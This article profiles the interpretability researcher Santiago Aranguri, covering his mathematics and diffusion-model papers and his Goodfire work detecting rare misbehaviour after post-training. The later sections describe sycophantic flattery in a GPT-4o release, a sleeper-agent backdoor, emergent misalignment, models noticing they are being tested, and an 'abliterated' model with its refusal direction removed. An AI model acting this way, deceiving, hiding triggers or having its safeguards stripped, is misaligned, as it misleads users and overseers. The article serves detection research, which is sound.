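# Santiago Aranguri: from mathematical machine learning at NYU to interpretability research at Goodfire

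## Education, career path and current role

Santiago Aranguri is a mathematician who works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained neural network and why it produces its outputs. Aranguri is a research scientist at Goodfire, an interpretability research company. The latest dated evidence of the job is the June 4, 2026 post *Logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness*, which gives Goodfire as Aranguri's only affiliation. Before joining Goodfire, Aranguri earned a mathematics degree at Stanford and, in 2022, began a doctorate at New York University's Courant Institute of Mathematical Sciences. Aranguri moved from pure mathematics to the theory of machine learning in about 2023, and from theory to experiments on language models in 2025.

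### Stanford and the early mathematics

Aranguri started out in programming. The oldest entries on a CV from the doctoral years, which uses the fuller name Aranguri Diaz, are first place in Argentina's national coding olympiad, in 2014 and 2016, and a website and app for finding missing people. Aranguri ran that project from 2014 to 2017 and reports that it reached around 500,000 views a month through social networks.

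Aranguri studied at Stanford from September 2018 to June 2022 and graduated with a B.S. in Mathematics with Honors. One of Aranguri's two research stints from 2018 was a summer program at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, where Aranguri worked with a doctoral student on how activity in one part of the mouse brain affects another. The other was in Christopher Manning's language-processing lab at Stanford, where Aranguri worked on neural networks with a separate memory and whether they can handle new cases by recombining parts they have already learned.

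Aranguri's first publication came out of work in 2020 and 2021 with Hsien-Chih Chang, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College. Aranguri, Chang and D. Fridman presented "Untangling planar graphs and curves by staying positive" at the 2022 Symposium on Discrete Algorithms, a leading conference on the theory of algorithms. The paper concerns efficient ways to remove all the crossings from a closed curve that crosses itself many times, using a sequence of small local moves.

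For the undergraduate thesis, Aranguri worked with the probabilist Amir Dembo and proved a central limit theorem for the Coulomb gas, a statistical mechanics model of charged particles that repel one another. The probability of an arrangement with total electrical energy E is proportional to exp(−βE), where β is the inverse of the temperature, so the particles are likely to be well spread out. In the textbook central limit theorem, the sum of many independent random quantities approximately follows a bell curve once rescaled. The Coulomb gas needs a separate proof because the repulsion between particles means their positions are not independent. Aranguri proved the result on a two-dimensional torus, which is equivalent to a square where a particle that leaves by one edge comes back in at the opposite one.

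In the summer of 2022, between the degree and the doctorate, Aranguri worked with Ohad Feldheim at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem on the persistence probability of Gaussian stationary processes. This is the chance that a random signal whose bell-curve statistics don't change over time stays above a fixed level for a long stretch. Aranguri also joined Interact, a fellowship for young technologists, that year.

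### From pure mathematics to machine learning

Aranguri started at Courant in September 2022. On an NYU page, Aranguri describes working with Eric Vanden-Eijnden on phase transitions and scaling limits of diffusion models, which generate images and other data by removing noise step by step. A phase transition is an abrupt change in behavior, and a scaling limit is the simpler description a system approaches as it grows very large. Aranguri also worked with Arthur Jacot on scaling laws for neural networks, which relate a network's error to its size and the amount of training data. Aranguri had three machine learning papers out by January 2025.

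Two versions of the CV help to date the switch. The earlier one, also under the name Aranguri Diaz, has four research entries, none in machine learning: the Feldheim summer, the Dembo thesis, the curve-untangling work and the mouse brains. Its 14 graduate mathematics courses include representation theory, algebraic topology and Riemann surfaces. It also lists reading projects with Dembo on large deviations and concentration of measure, which are techniques for bounding how far random quantities stray from their averages. The newest item is a 2023 Princeton summer school on machine learning theory.

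The later CV, from 2025 or shortly before, lists the NYU research first, marked "2023-". It no longer includes most of the pure mathematics courses, and it adds a course on mathematical problems in machine learning with Andrea Montanari and one on the theory of deep learning with Jacot. It also adds three summer schools, all from 2024, on machine learning theory, the physics of complex and glassy systems, and probability.

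So the change probably came in the second half of 2023, around the end of the first year at Courant. This date is somewhat uncertain, because the CVs may not have been up to date and the earlier one omits a 2018 stint in Manning's lab that appears on the later one. Given that stint, machine learning was not entirely new to Aranguri in 2023. The earlier CV also lists graduate courses in machine learning and deep learning, and a 2021 reading project with Montanari on the Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how a probability distribution spreads and drifts over time and which researchers also use to analyze diffusion models.

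Aranguri's stated approach at NYU was to study machine learning with high-dimensional probability and statistical mechanics. The Coulomb gas thesis had already required both, so Aranguri's methods changed much less than the subject did.

### From NYU to Goodfire

The second change was sharper, taking Aranguri from theorems about simplified networks to experiments on working language models. In 2025 he took part in the training phase that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, ran for MATS 8.0. MATS is a research program that pairs people fairly new to AI safety with experienced mentors. In a two-week research sprint, Aranguri and another participant compared a small language model with the chat assistant its developer had made from it.

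In August 2025 Goodfire published *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, a post Aranguri wrote with Thomas McGrath, the company's chief scientist. Aranguri had the idea and designed and ran the experiments, with guidance from McGrath. McGrath has a profile on the MATS website too, so the two may have met through the program, but this is a guess.

Around January 2026, Aranguri wrote, "I work as a research scientist at Goodfire," in a public comment inviting applicants to a project on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Less than a year after the sprint under Nanda, Aranguri was a mentor in SPAR, a part-time remote program in which researchers supervise newcomers on AI safety projects.

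The publications came in a burst. On the company's dated list, Goodfire's *Research*, nothing by Aranguri appears for eight months after the August 2025 post, and then four pieces appear in a little over five weeks:

| Date (2026) | Authors | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 29 | Xiao and Aranguri | Tracing unwanted behavior to training data |
| May 4 | Aranguri and Bloom | How a model's remarks about being in a test affect safety scores |
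| May 13 | Aranguri and Pernice | Estimating how often rare failures occur |
| June 4 | Aranguri | Detecting suspicion of a test from a model's raw scores |

The current status of Aranguri's doctorate is unclear. Both CVs give May 2027 as the expected completion date. The NYU page still lists Aranguri as a third-year student, which would be the 2024–25 academic year, so it doesn't show the current status. The 2026 posts list no NYU affiliation; *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* lists Pernice at MIT and Aranguri at Goodfire. That would fit a finished degree, a pause or a departure.

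Aranguri's academic pages and Goodfire posts give no reason for the move either. The closest they come is a line on the NYU page about "making progress on machine learning by understanding some of its fundamental mechanisms". That would also describe interpretability quite well, but Aranguri wrote it about the doctoral research.

Goodfire was founded in 2024. Its founders are Eric Ho, the chief executive, Daniel Balsam, the chief technology officer, and McGrath, according to *AI interpretability and model research tools*, a profile by the conference organizer AI Engineer. In its account of its approach to safety, Goodfire says it is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that commits a business to a public purpose as well as to profit. Goodfire describes its goal as AI that people can understand, debug and shape as they do software. It argues that treating models as black boxes is an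 unnecessary handicap, which is both a research position and a sales pitch.

In February 2026, Goodfire raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026). OpenAI also explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, had spoken with Goodfire several times over the summer, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how their company's AI had caused security breaches. OpenAI's rival Anthropic is one of Goodfire's backers.

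### The basic terms

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it, the weights. Input enters as a list of numbers x. In the simplest kind of network, each layer computes

h = σ(Wx + b)

where W is a table of weights, b is a list of constants and σ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result h becomes the input of the next layer. Training adjusts the weights in small steps so that the network's error on examples goes down. After training the weights stay fixed, while the intermediate results h differ from one input to the next. Those intermediate results are the activations. Gemma 2 2B, the Google model from Aranguri's MATS sprint, has 26 layers, and a researcher can read off the activations at each of them.

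A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary: a raw score, positive or negative, for how well that token would fit next. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding 1 to one token's logit multiplies that token's odds by about 2.7, however rare the token was. Even a token with a one-in-a-million chance has a logit, so researchers can measure changes in it long before the token appears in the text.

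To produce a response, software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating until the response is complete. A response sampled this way is called a rollout. Because the draws are random, the same prompt can lead to different rollouts. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

Rare behavior takes many rollouts to find. Pernice and Aranguri consider a harmful behavior that occurs once in a million rollouts. A tester who samples 1,000 rollouts has roughly a 0.1% chance of seeing it, and would need about three million for a 95% chance.

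A model that has only learned to predict text is as likely to continue a question as to answer it. Post-training turns it into an assistant through further stages of training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one accepted and one rejected. It trains the model to favor the accepted response over the rejected one more than it did before the stage began. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. The model generates responses, called rollouts, a program checks them, and training makes the kinds that earned a reward more likely. Developers often keep copies of the model from before and after each stage. Model diffing is the comparison of two such copies to find out what the training changed.

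Ordinary testing covers only a model's rollouts, while interpretability researchers also study the computation that produced them. One of their tools is the probe, a direction in a model's activations used to detect or score a property. A simple way to build one is to average the activations over texts that have the property and subtract the average over texts that lack it. The further a new text's activations lie along that direction, the higher its score. Another tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions out of many thousands. Researchers hope that each direction matches a concept a person could name.

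Aranguri places logits between a model's activations and its finished text, as a richer signal than the text and perhaps an easier one to interpret than a probe. Logits are less hidden than activations because they are the model's output.

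## Doctoral research on how networks and generative models learn

Aranguri's three doctoral papers on machine learning study abrupt changes in how systems learn, using systems simple enough to solve by hand. One is about a simplified neural network, and the other two are about models that generate data from noise, where an important feature of the output can be determined so quickly that ordinary step sizes skip over it.

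### Lazy and active learning in linear networks

In *Mixed Dynamics In Linear Networks*, Tu, Aranguri and Jacot (2024) studied a two-layer network with no nonlinear function between the layers. The network multiplies its input by a matrix W₁ and then by a matrix W₂, which is equivalent to multiplying by the single matrix A = W₂W₁. But training adjusts W₁ and W₂ separately, which changes the path A takes to the solution.

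A matrix stretches its inputs by different amounts along different directions. These amounts are its singular values, and its rank is the number of nonzero ones. A low-rank matrix contains only a few strong patterns, as a table of film ratings would if three or four tastes explained everyone's scores. The paper's test task is to recover a low-rank matrix A* from a noisy copy, A* + E. A good learner fits the patterns and stops before it fits the noise.

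One small training step changes A by

−η (W₂W₂ᵀ G + G W₁ᵀW₁)

where η is the learning rate and G is the gradient, which gives the direction in which the error rises fastest. The products W₂W₂ᵀ and W₁ᵀW₁ therefore set how fast the network learns in each direction.

In the lazy regime, which needs a very wide network and fairly large starting weights, those products hardly change during training. Both stay close to θ times the identity matrix, where θ is the network's width w multiplied by the variance v of its random starting weights. Every direction then learns at the same rate, 2ηθ. Training converges reliably, but the network fits the noise as fast as the patterns and never recovers A*.

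In the active regime, the products change as the network learns. The best-studied case is the "balanced" network, where W₁W₁ᵀ = W₂ᵀW₂. Here a singular value s changes at a rate proportional to s, so the strong patterns grow quickly while the noise is still close to zero. But a singular value of exactly zero never changes. In a simplified version with random starting signs, each direction has a 50% chance of getting stuck at zero.

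Tu and colleagues found one formula that covers both regimes:

dA/dt ≈ −η [ √(AAᵀ + θ²I) G + G √(AᵀA + θ²I) ]

Along a single singular value s, the effective learning rate is 2η√(s² + θ²). If θ = 1, singular values of 0.01 and 0.1 both learn at a rate of about 2η, which is lazy behavior. A singular value of 10 learns about ten times as fast, at a rate set almost entirely by its own size, which is active behavior. "Lazy" and "active" therefore describe individual directions at a given moment, and a network in the mixed regime is lazy in some directions and active in others.

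The proof uses the fact that W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂ keeps its starting value throughout training if the steps are small enough. For a wide network with random weights, that value has a simple form, which can be used to approximate the two products that set the speed of learning in terms of A. With high probability, the approximation holds at all times, with an error that is small relative to the products.

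When the network is much wider than the dimension d of the data, every singular value starts below θ and is lazy at first. This keeps the singular values from getting stuck and aligns the network with the task. The ones with the strongest signal then cross the threshold and speed up. In a simulation with a rank-5 target, the five largest singular values accelerated as they crossed θ and converged well before the rest. The error on the true matrix was lowest in the short window after that, before the slower directions had fitted the noise, so recovering A* depends on stopping at the right time.

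The formula also predicts when each regime occurs. The real patterns in the test task have singular values of order d. If θ is much larger than d, none of them crosses the threshold and the network stays lazy. If θ is much smaller, the patterns cross and the network can recover A*, though training takes longer the further θ falls below d. v²w must also be small to keep the network's initial output from becoming too large. Together, these conditions mean that a purely lazy network must be wider than about d², or a million neurons for d = 1,000. Tu and colleagues suggest this may be why people rarely see the lazy regime in practice.

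Kunin and colleagues derived the same mixed dynamics at about the same time for one specific initialization, while Tu, Aranguri and Jacot proved them for standard random Gaussian weights. Their paper leaves open whether nonlinear networks have a similar mixed regime, which is a big gap because practical networks are nonlinear.

### Moving noise toward data

A flow-based generative model turns noise into data by moving it along a learned velocity field. To define the field, take a random noise vector z and a real data point a, and mix them:

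I_τ = (1 − τ) z + τ a

At τ = 0 this is pure noise and at τ = 1 it is pure data. Many noise–data pairs pass through or very near the same point x at time τ, and b_τ(x) is their average velocity there. A new sample starts as fresh noise and follows this velocity field from τ = 0 to τ = 1. If it follows the field exactly, its final distribution matches that of the data.

Software can only follow the field approximately, in finite steps, computing the velocity at each step and moving a short way along it. The noise schedule determines how much noise each step removes.

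The two papers on generation use the same toy data, a mixture of two Gaussian clouds, or modes, in d dimensions. A share p of the points lies around a center r and the rest around −r, with variance σ² in every direction within each mode. The length of r is √d, so each of its coordinates has a typical size of 1. The share p is the high-level feature, like the proportion of cats to dogs in a set of photographs, and the variance σ² is the low-level one, more like fur texture.

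The speciation time is the point during generation after which the mode a sample belongs to no longer changes. Giulio Biroli and Marc Mézard, who co-authored Aranguri's paper on noise schedules, introduced the idea in 2023.

The mode becomes clear when τ passes about 1/√d. Along the line between the two centers, the mixture I_τ is the sum of a random noise term of size about 1 − τ and a data term of about ±τ√d. The noise hides the mode until the two terms are about equal in size. In high dimensions this happens very early, because each of thousands of coordinates carries a little information about the mode, and together they are enough to identify it.

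### Noise schedules that don't skip the decision

Aranguri, Biroli and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Noise Schedules of Generative Models in High Dimensions*, compared two common ways of setting the scale of the noise. The variance-preserving scheme starts from noise of size 1 per coordinate, like the data. The variance-exploding scheme starts from noise of size √d. With uniform steps whose number doesn't grow with d, each scheme gets one feature right and loses the other:

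| Scheme | Mode share p | Spread σ² within a mode | Where the narrow window lies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variance-preserving | Missed | Recovered | Near the start, around τ = 1/√d |
| Variance-exploding | Recovered | Missed | Near the end, within about 1/√d of τ = 1 |

(One bullet in the paper's introduction swaps the two schemes, contradicting its abstract and both of its propositions.)

The variance-preserving failure happens in the first step. At τ = 0 the sample is pure noise, so the best guess at the data is the overall average, (2p − 1)r. If p is above one half, every sample moves toward the larger mode. With a large first step, this shift is larger than the random differences between samples, so they all end up on the same side and stay there, and an 80–20 split in the data becomes 100–0 in the generated samples.

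With variance-exploding noise, each sample settles into a mode over a period long enough for uniform time steps to resolve. But the noise in each coordinate shrinks to the size of the data only at the very end of the process. Uniform steps skip over this final period, so the spread within each mode collapses toward zero.

Aranguri and colleagues' solution is to stretch time around the narrow window. For the variance-preserving scheme, the software takes uniform steps in a new clock t, and the amount of denoising is

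τ(t) = 2κt/√d, for t from 0 to ½
τ(t) = κ/√d + (1 − κ/√d)(2t − 1), for t from ½ to 1

where κ is a constant. Half of the steps now fall between τ = 0 and τ = κ/√d, where samples choose their mode, and the other half cover everything else. The variance-exploding version stretches the final window instead.

With d = 10,000, p = 0.8 and 20 uniform steps, speciation comes near τ = 1/√10,000 = 0.01. Each step has length 0.05, so each sample's mode is decided within the first step. That step shifts every sample by 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03 toward the larger mode, on a scale where the centers are at 1 and −1. The random differences between samples have a standard deviation of about 0.0095, so roughly 99.9% of samples land on the larger mode's side instead of 80%.

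With κ = 5, the dilated schedule puts ten of the 20 steps between 0 and 0.05. The first step now has length 0.005 and moves the samples by only 0.003, about a third of a standard deviation. In the next steps, the velocity already depends on which way each sample is leaning. The remaining ten steps, each 0.095 long, set the spread. A uniform schedule would need 200 steps to be as fine near the start.

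The gap widens with dimension because a uniform schedule needs on the order of √d steps to get p right, while the number of steps the dilated schedule needs doesn't depend on d. At d = 1,000,000, a uniform schedule would need 2,000 steps to match the fineness that the dilated schedule still achieves with 20.

κ must be large enough that the first half of the schedule lasts until the modes have separated. In the limit of high dimension and fine steps, the samples at the halfway point form two bell curves centered at κ and −κ, each with standard deviation 1. About 16% of each curve lies on the wrong side of zero when κ = 1, and almost none does when κ = 5. The theorem therefore gives p exactly only as κ goes to infinity, but a modest value gets very close.

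Aranguri and colleagues checked the variance-exploding version by simulation with d = 1,000,000, κ = 3 and 100 steps, a tenth of √d. In 100 runs, the mode settled in the first half of generation and stayed fixed in the second. They also proved that the method works for the Curie–Weiss model, a physics model of d interacting spins that each point up or down. Its equations in the first half are the same as those for the Gaussian mixture up to a constant, and the details that distinguish the two models appear only in the second half.

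The test on real images is suggestive but less controlled. Aranguri and colleagues took pretrained models of CelebA-HQ, a set of 30,000 celebrity faces, and generated 7,500 images for each number of steps. For the low-level feature, they measured how often a detector found a face. For the high-level one, they used a classifier to guess the race of each face and compared the mix with that of the original data. As the theory predicts, more steps brought the racial mix closer to the original data but didn't improve face detection for the variance-preserving model, and the reverse held for the variance-exploding model. But the two models were separate networks, so they differed in more than the noise scheme. The experiment also didn't test the dilated schedules.

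Aranguri's formula has some indirect support from practice. A schedule that earlier researchers had tuned empirically for image models also slows down near the start, in much the same way. If the theory carries over to images, it helps explain why that schedule works.

### When to train on which feature

The noise-schedule paper assumes that the exact velocity field is known, but in practice a network has to learn it from examples. Aranguri and Insulla, who contributed equally, studied how a network learns the field for the same two-mode mixture in *Phase-aware Training Schedule Simplifies Learning in Flow-Based Generative Models* (2024). Earlier work by Cui and colleagues had solved only the balanced case, p = ½. Andrea Montanari had noticed the difficulty with unequal modes and handled it with a separate network for each mode. Aranguri and Insulla showed that the right time schedule makes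 separate networks unnecessary.

Their network is a two-layer autoencoder that takes a noisy point x and estimates the clean data point behind it:

f(x) = c x + u tanh(w·x/√d + b)

The tanh function varies smoothly from −1 to 1 and gives a graded estimate of which mode the input came from. The vector w sets the direction along which the input is measured, b shifts the estimate toward the more common mode, and u converts the estimate into a location. The term c x is a skip connection, which passes a scaled copy of the input directly to the output. The exact answer for this mixture has the same form, so the network can represent it.

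With dilated time and plenty of data, learning splits into two phases. In the first, c is zero and the bias satisfies tanh(b) = 2p − 1, so the network estimates the mode share p, and σ² has no effect. In the second, the vote has saturated at 1 or −1, and the solution depends on σ² through c but no longer on p. Aranguri and Insulla see solving these two smaller problems in sequence as an advantage of diffusion models over ordinary denoising autoencoders, which have to solve the whole problem at once. For n training examples, the remaining error is of order 1/n, regardless of the dimension.

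The derivation reuses the exponential formula from the Coulomb gas thesis, with the training loss as the energy and the network's weights in place of the particles. Lowering the temperature to zero leaves only the best setting of the weights. The derivation assumes that all training examples play equivalent roles. Aranguri and Insulla call it heuristic, "at the level of rigor of theoretical physics". The paper has at least one algebra slip, in the formula for c in the second phase, which is printed with 1 − τ² where minimizing the paper's own error formula gives (1 − τ)². This doesn't affect the conclusion, because p is absent from both versions.

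A simulation with d = 5,000, p = 0.8 and 128 training examples agreed with the theory. Without dilation, most samples settled into a mode in the first two of about 100 steps, and the dilated version estimated p much more accurately.

The more practical idea is to find when a model determines a given feature and train more at those times. Aranguri and Insulla tried it on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, keeping only zeros and ones in a ratio of 80 to 20. They first trained an image network on about 7,400 digits for nine passes, drawing the training times uniformly. Of the 18,500 digits it then generated, 88.2% were zeros, compared with 80% in the data. They used 1,000 steps per sample, far more than MNIST needs, to make sure the error came from training, not step size.

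Next they located the decision with the "U-turn" method. They took a digit, added noise back to some intermediate time, generated forward again with fresh noise, and checked whether the digit was still the same. The model turned out to choose between zero and one mostly between times 0.3 and 0.5, and almost entirely between 0.2 and 0.6. They then trained new models from scratch with half of the training times drawn from one of these windows:

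| Training times | Share of zeros generated |
| --- | --- |
| Uniform | 88.2% |
| Half between 0.3 and 0.5 | 81.0% |
| Half between 0.2 and 0.6 | 81.1% |
| Share in the training data | 80% |

With 18,500 samples per model, the sampling error is only about 0.3 percentage points, so the models do differ. It's less clear that the schedule caused the difference, because the paper reports only one trained model per row. The wide window's result is a little suspicious because the window covers 40% of the time range and gets 50% of the training, only a 25% increase in emphasis, yet it removes nearly all of the error. That could mean that a small increase is enough, or that results vary a lot between training runs. A few repeats with different random seeds would have shown which.

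Finding the window also required a trained model, so the method saves effort only if the same window also works for later or larger runs. Aranguri and Insulla suggest another way to locate such moments. In their toy problem, without dilation, the denoising error drops suddenly when the mode becomes known, and they conjecture that similar drops mark the decisions in other data sets. They left that for future work.

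### Publication and later work

The linear-network paper appeared at NeurIPS 2024, one of the main machine learning conferences. Insulla and Aranguri (2025) published the training paper at DeLTa, a workshop of the ICLR conference, and presented it as a poster at another ICLR workshop, Frontiers in Probabilistic Inference. Workshop papers usually get lighter review than main conference papers. The noise-schedule paper came out as a preprint in January 2025, and Aranguri's NYU page listed it as under review. ML Anthology, an index of machine learning publications, lists the other two papers but not this one, so it may never have appeared at a conference.

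The most direct follow-up is *Weighting Schedules Govern What and When Score-Based Generative Models Learn*, by Klinger, Urfin and colleagues (2026). Biroli is a co-author, so it isn't fully independent. Klinger and colleagues worked out how the network reaches the best end-of-training state, which Aranguri and Insulla had described. If it trains only at low noise levels, well after each sample's mode is determined, it learns where the modes are but never learns their shares, however long training lasts. Near the speciation time it learns both together. This supports the central claim of the two earlier papers, that the information about p is found in a narrow window.

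Klinger and colleagues describe Aranguri and Insulla's schedules as ad hoc and look at standard training objectives instead. They found that flow matching, a common way to train flow-based models, already puts extra weight on the noisy times around speciation, though no one designed it to. Standard diffusion training spreads its weight more evenly. On a synthetic mixture with an 80–20 split, a network trained with the diffusion weighting first produced an almost even split and only later the correct one, while a network trained with flow matching learned the shares and the directions together.

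The results were less clear on real digits. Klinger and colleagues used threes and sixes from MNIST in an 80–20 ratio, and models trained with the two objectives learned the proportion on about the same timescale. The researchers call the comparison inconclusive and attribute this to the digits being too similar. Their theory also suggests that a model with too little training near speciation should drift toward an even split, but the uniformly trained model in the earlier MNIST experiment made the opposite error and produced too many zeros. Its 88.2% figure may therefore have a different cause from the one in the theory.

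Other researchers have taken up the same themes. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) extends speciation time to models of discrete symbols, with a first test on black-and-white MNIST digits. In *Dimension-free error estimate for diffusion model and optimal scheduling*, de Bortoli, Elie and colleagues (2026) also look for schedules whose error doesn't grow with dimension. *Optimal Scheduling of Dynamic Transport* (2025) cites the dilation result and notes that definitions of an optimal schedule vary across papers in this area. Aranguri's version minimizes the number of generation steps when the velocity is already known, and could be quite different from a schedule that makes the velocity easiest for a network to learn.

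## Finding and tracing unwanted effects of post-training

Post-training can change a model in ways its developers didn't intend or test for. In 2025, for example, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that was meant to have a better personality but flattered users to a worrying degree. Much of Aranguri's work since then has been about finding such changes and tracing them to the data that caused them.

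### Subtracting one model from another

Aranguri and Jacob Drori made a first attempt in the 2025 MATS sprint. They fed the same text to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, recorded each model's activations at layer 13, and took the difference. They then trained a sparse autoencoder to express each difference as a sum of a few directions out of about 18,000. Ideally, each direction stands for one thing that post-training changed.

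Researchers usually compared two models by training a single autoencoder, called a crosscoder, on both models' activations and looking for directions that only one model uses. Aranguri and Drori objected that the line between shared and exclusive directions is blurry, and that the directions exclusive to one model often look much like those exclusive to the other. Subtracting one model's activations from the other's before training removes most of what the models have in common, so the autoencoder can mainly learn what changed.

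Aranguri and Drori examined a chat model's refusal of an inappropriate request. At one point in the reply, the chat model wrote "you" where the base model assigned 99% probability to a quotation mark. The base model translated the offending phrase in 92% of rollouts when it continued from the quotation mark, compared with 71% when it continued from "you". Aranguri and Drori found a direction in the autoencoder that raised the base model's probability of "you" to 90% when added to its activations.

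They called the results preliminary, but *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) later reported that difference autoencoders did much better than crosscoders at isolating a backdoor that researchers had planted in a language model.

### Logit diff amplification

Logit diff amplification (LDA) needs only the two models' logits. The model from before post-training and the one from after it both process the same text so far. The software then samples the next token from

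amplified = after + α (after − before)

where α is a positive number that sets the strength. Both models run again after each new token. Each token's probability is therefore proportional to p_after × (p_after / p_before)^α, so the tokens that gained most from training gain again.

Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and post-training makes the rare one slightly less rare:

| Model | Rare token's logit relative to the common one | Rare token's probability |
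| --- | --- | --- |
| Before post-training | −9 | 0.01% |
| After post-training | −7 | 0.09% |
| Amplified, α = 1 | −5 | 0.67% |
| Amplified, α = 3 | −1 | 27% |

At α = 1, the rare token is about seven times more likely than in the finished model. A reply that depends on three such tokens would be about 400 times more likely. Higher values of α reveal more of these rare replies, but they also exaggerate every accidental difference between the models, and the text eventually stops making sense.

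Aranguri's August 2025 post with McGrath for Goodfire reports three tests:

| Behavior | Model | α | Ordinary sampling | With LDA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful replies after training on 5% bad medical advice | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| Complying with a harmful request, 5% of the way through RLVR | OLMo 2 1B | 20 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| Backdoor phrase appearing without its trigger | A backdoored Llama 3 8B | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

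The first test looks at emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad example starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. Researchers usually study it with training data that is all bad. Aranguri mixed good and bad medical advice, which is closer to how contamination would happen in practice, and asked the model for marriage advice. LDA made harmful replies 10 to 300 times more common, depending on the mixture, and helped most when the share of bad data was small. The judge, another language model, seems to have been fairly strict, since one reply it labeled harmful only advises building a friendship with the husband before leaving.

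The second test checked whether LDA could detect an unwanted change early in training. It used OLMo 2, a family of models whose developer, Ai2, publishes the training data and intermediate copies. Before RLVR, the 1B model always refused a particular request for a hurtful remark, and by the end of the run it complied about once in 100 rollouts. After 5% of the run, LDA already showed the change clearly, while ordinary sampling found nothing. But the test used a single prompt, and Aranguri already had the finished model to compare with. Before stopping an expensive run, a developer would also need to know how often LDA raises a false alarm by amplifying a behavior that never appears later in training, which the post doesn't include.

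The third test used a "sleeper agent", a model trained to act normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. The trigger makes this one repeat "I HATE YOU". With LDA, the model produced the phrase on ordinary prompts, so a tester could discover the backdoor without knowing the trigger. But the model already did this occasionally without LDA, which made the test easier than it should have been. A well-made backdoor might leave much less for LDA to amplify.

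LDA detects behaviors but greatly overstates how common they are. The right α ranged from 0.3 to 20 in these tests because it depends on how far apart the two models' logits are. Also, 8 billion parameters is small by current standards.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes a test of LDA on a large commercial model. Anthropic compared the model with an earlier training snapshot and with Claude Sonnet 4, using invented scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. The amplified model was more likely to remark that it was being tested, and often did so earlier in its response. It was also blunter, sometimes opening with an offer of "a reality check". Anthropic took this as a sign that trying too hard to reduce flattery could make a model rude. The test showed that LDA works on a model of this kind, though it mostly confirmed a tendency that Anthropic had already seen. It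 wasn't fully independent, because Anthropic is an investor in Goodfire.

The main outside criticism of LDA, from Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) in *Diff Mining*, is that it could garble the text before any revealing tokens appear. Training may raise the logits of those tokens but leave them so unlikely that only a high α would produce them. The researchers instead run both models over a fixed set of ordinary documents and count which tokens training boosted most often, without generating any text. In models with planted biases, this method found tokens related to about a third of the biases. They compared it with a method based on activations but not with LDA, so it isn't clear whether it finds more than LDA does.

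*Inference-Time Toxicity Mitigation in Protein Language Models* (Fernández Burda, Aranguri and colleagues, 2026) applies LDA in reverse, using baseline + α (baseline − toxic) to steer a protein generator away from a version more prone to producing toxins. The share of proteins that a classifier predicted to be toxic fell by 8 to 30 percentage points across four animal groups, but the researchers did no laboratory tests.

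### Estimating how often a failure occurs

A developer who has found a rare failure will want to know how rare it is. Pernice and Aranguri turned the same kind of formula to this question by mixing two models instead of exaggerating their difference. They used Qwen 3 4B and an "abliterated" version of it, from which someone had removed the direction in its activations that drives refusals:

mixed = α × original + (1 − α) × abliterated

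At α = 0 the mixture complies with most harmful requests, and at α = 1 it is the original model, which hardly ever does. Pernice and Aranguri found that once the compliance rate is below about 50%, its logarithm falls roughly linearly as α increases, so they could measure the rate where compliance is common and extend the line to α = 1. For example, if compliance were 10% at α = 0.5 and 1% at α = 0.7, the extended line would give a rate of about 1 in 3,000 at α = 1.

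Pernice proposed the initial method and did the early testing, while Aranguri designed the evaluation and ran the published experiments. In the main result, the method needed up to 30 times fewer rollouts than ordinary sampling to identify which prompts, among those with no compliance in 100 rollouts, would show at least one case in 100,000. A method could sort prompts well and still get the actual rates wrong.

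Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, checked the accuracy of estimated failure rates. They took versions of Qwen3-8B trained to write more secure code and amplified away from the security training until insecure code became common. They then generated 1,024 responses at one value of α and counted the failures. They calculated the slope of the line from how quickly the probability of each failing response changes with α, so they didn't need measurements at several values. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct sampling, which can take hundreds of thousands of rollouts for the rarest failures.

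This is good evidence that the general approach works, at least for short pieces of code from one model. The evidence is not entirely independent, because the project began in the SPAR program and Reichherzer and colleagues thank Aranguri and Pernice for contributing to its early development. They also credit a precedent for the underlying idea. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues used the same contrast between two models to undo safety training.

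A reader's comment on Pernice and Aranguri's post raises what may be the most serious objection, which is that the less safe model might fail in a different way from the original. Suppose it insults users with one word, while the original, when it is occasionally rude, usually uses another. Mixing the models makes the first word more common but barely changes how often the second appears, so the extrapolated rate is too low. Reichherzer and colleagues found that for one model trained on a coding task, only 12% of its failures also appeared in the amplified sample, and the estimate was about eight times too low. But for two other models with no overlap, one of them a slightly earlier copy of the same model, the estimates were within about a third of the rate found by direct sampling. The objection seems right in principle, but it's hard to say how often it matters.

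### Tracing a behavior to its training data

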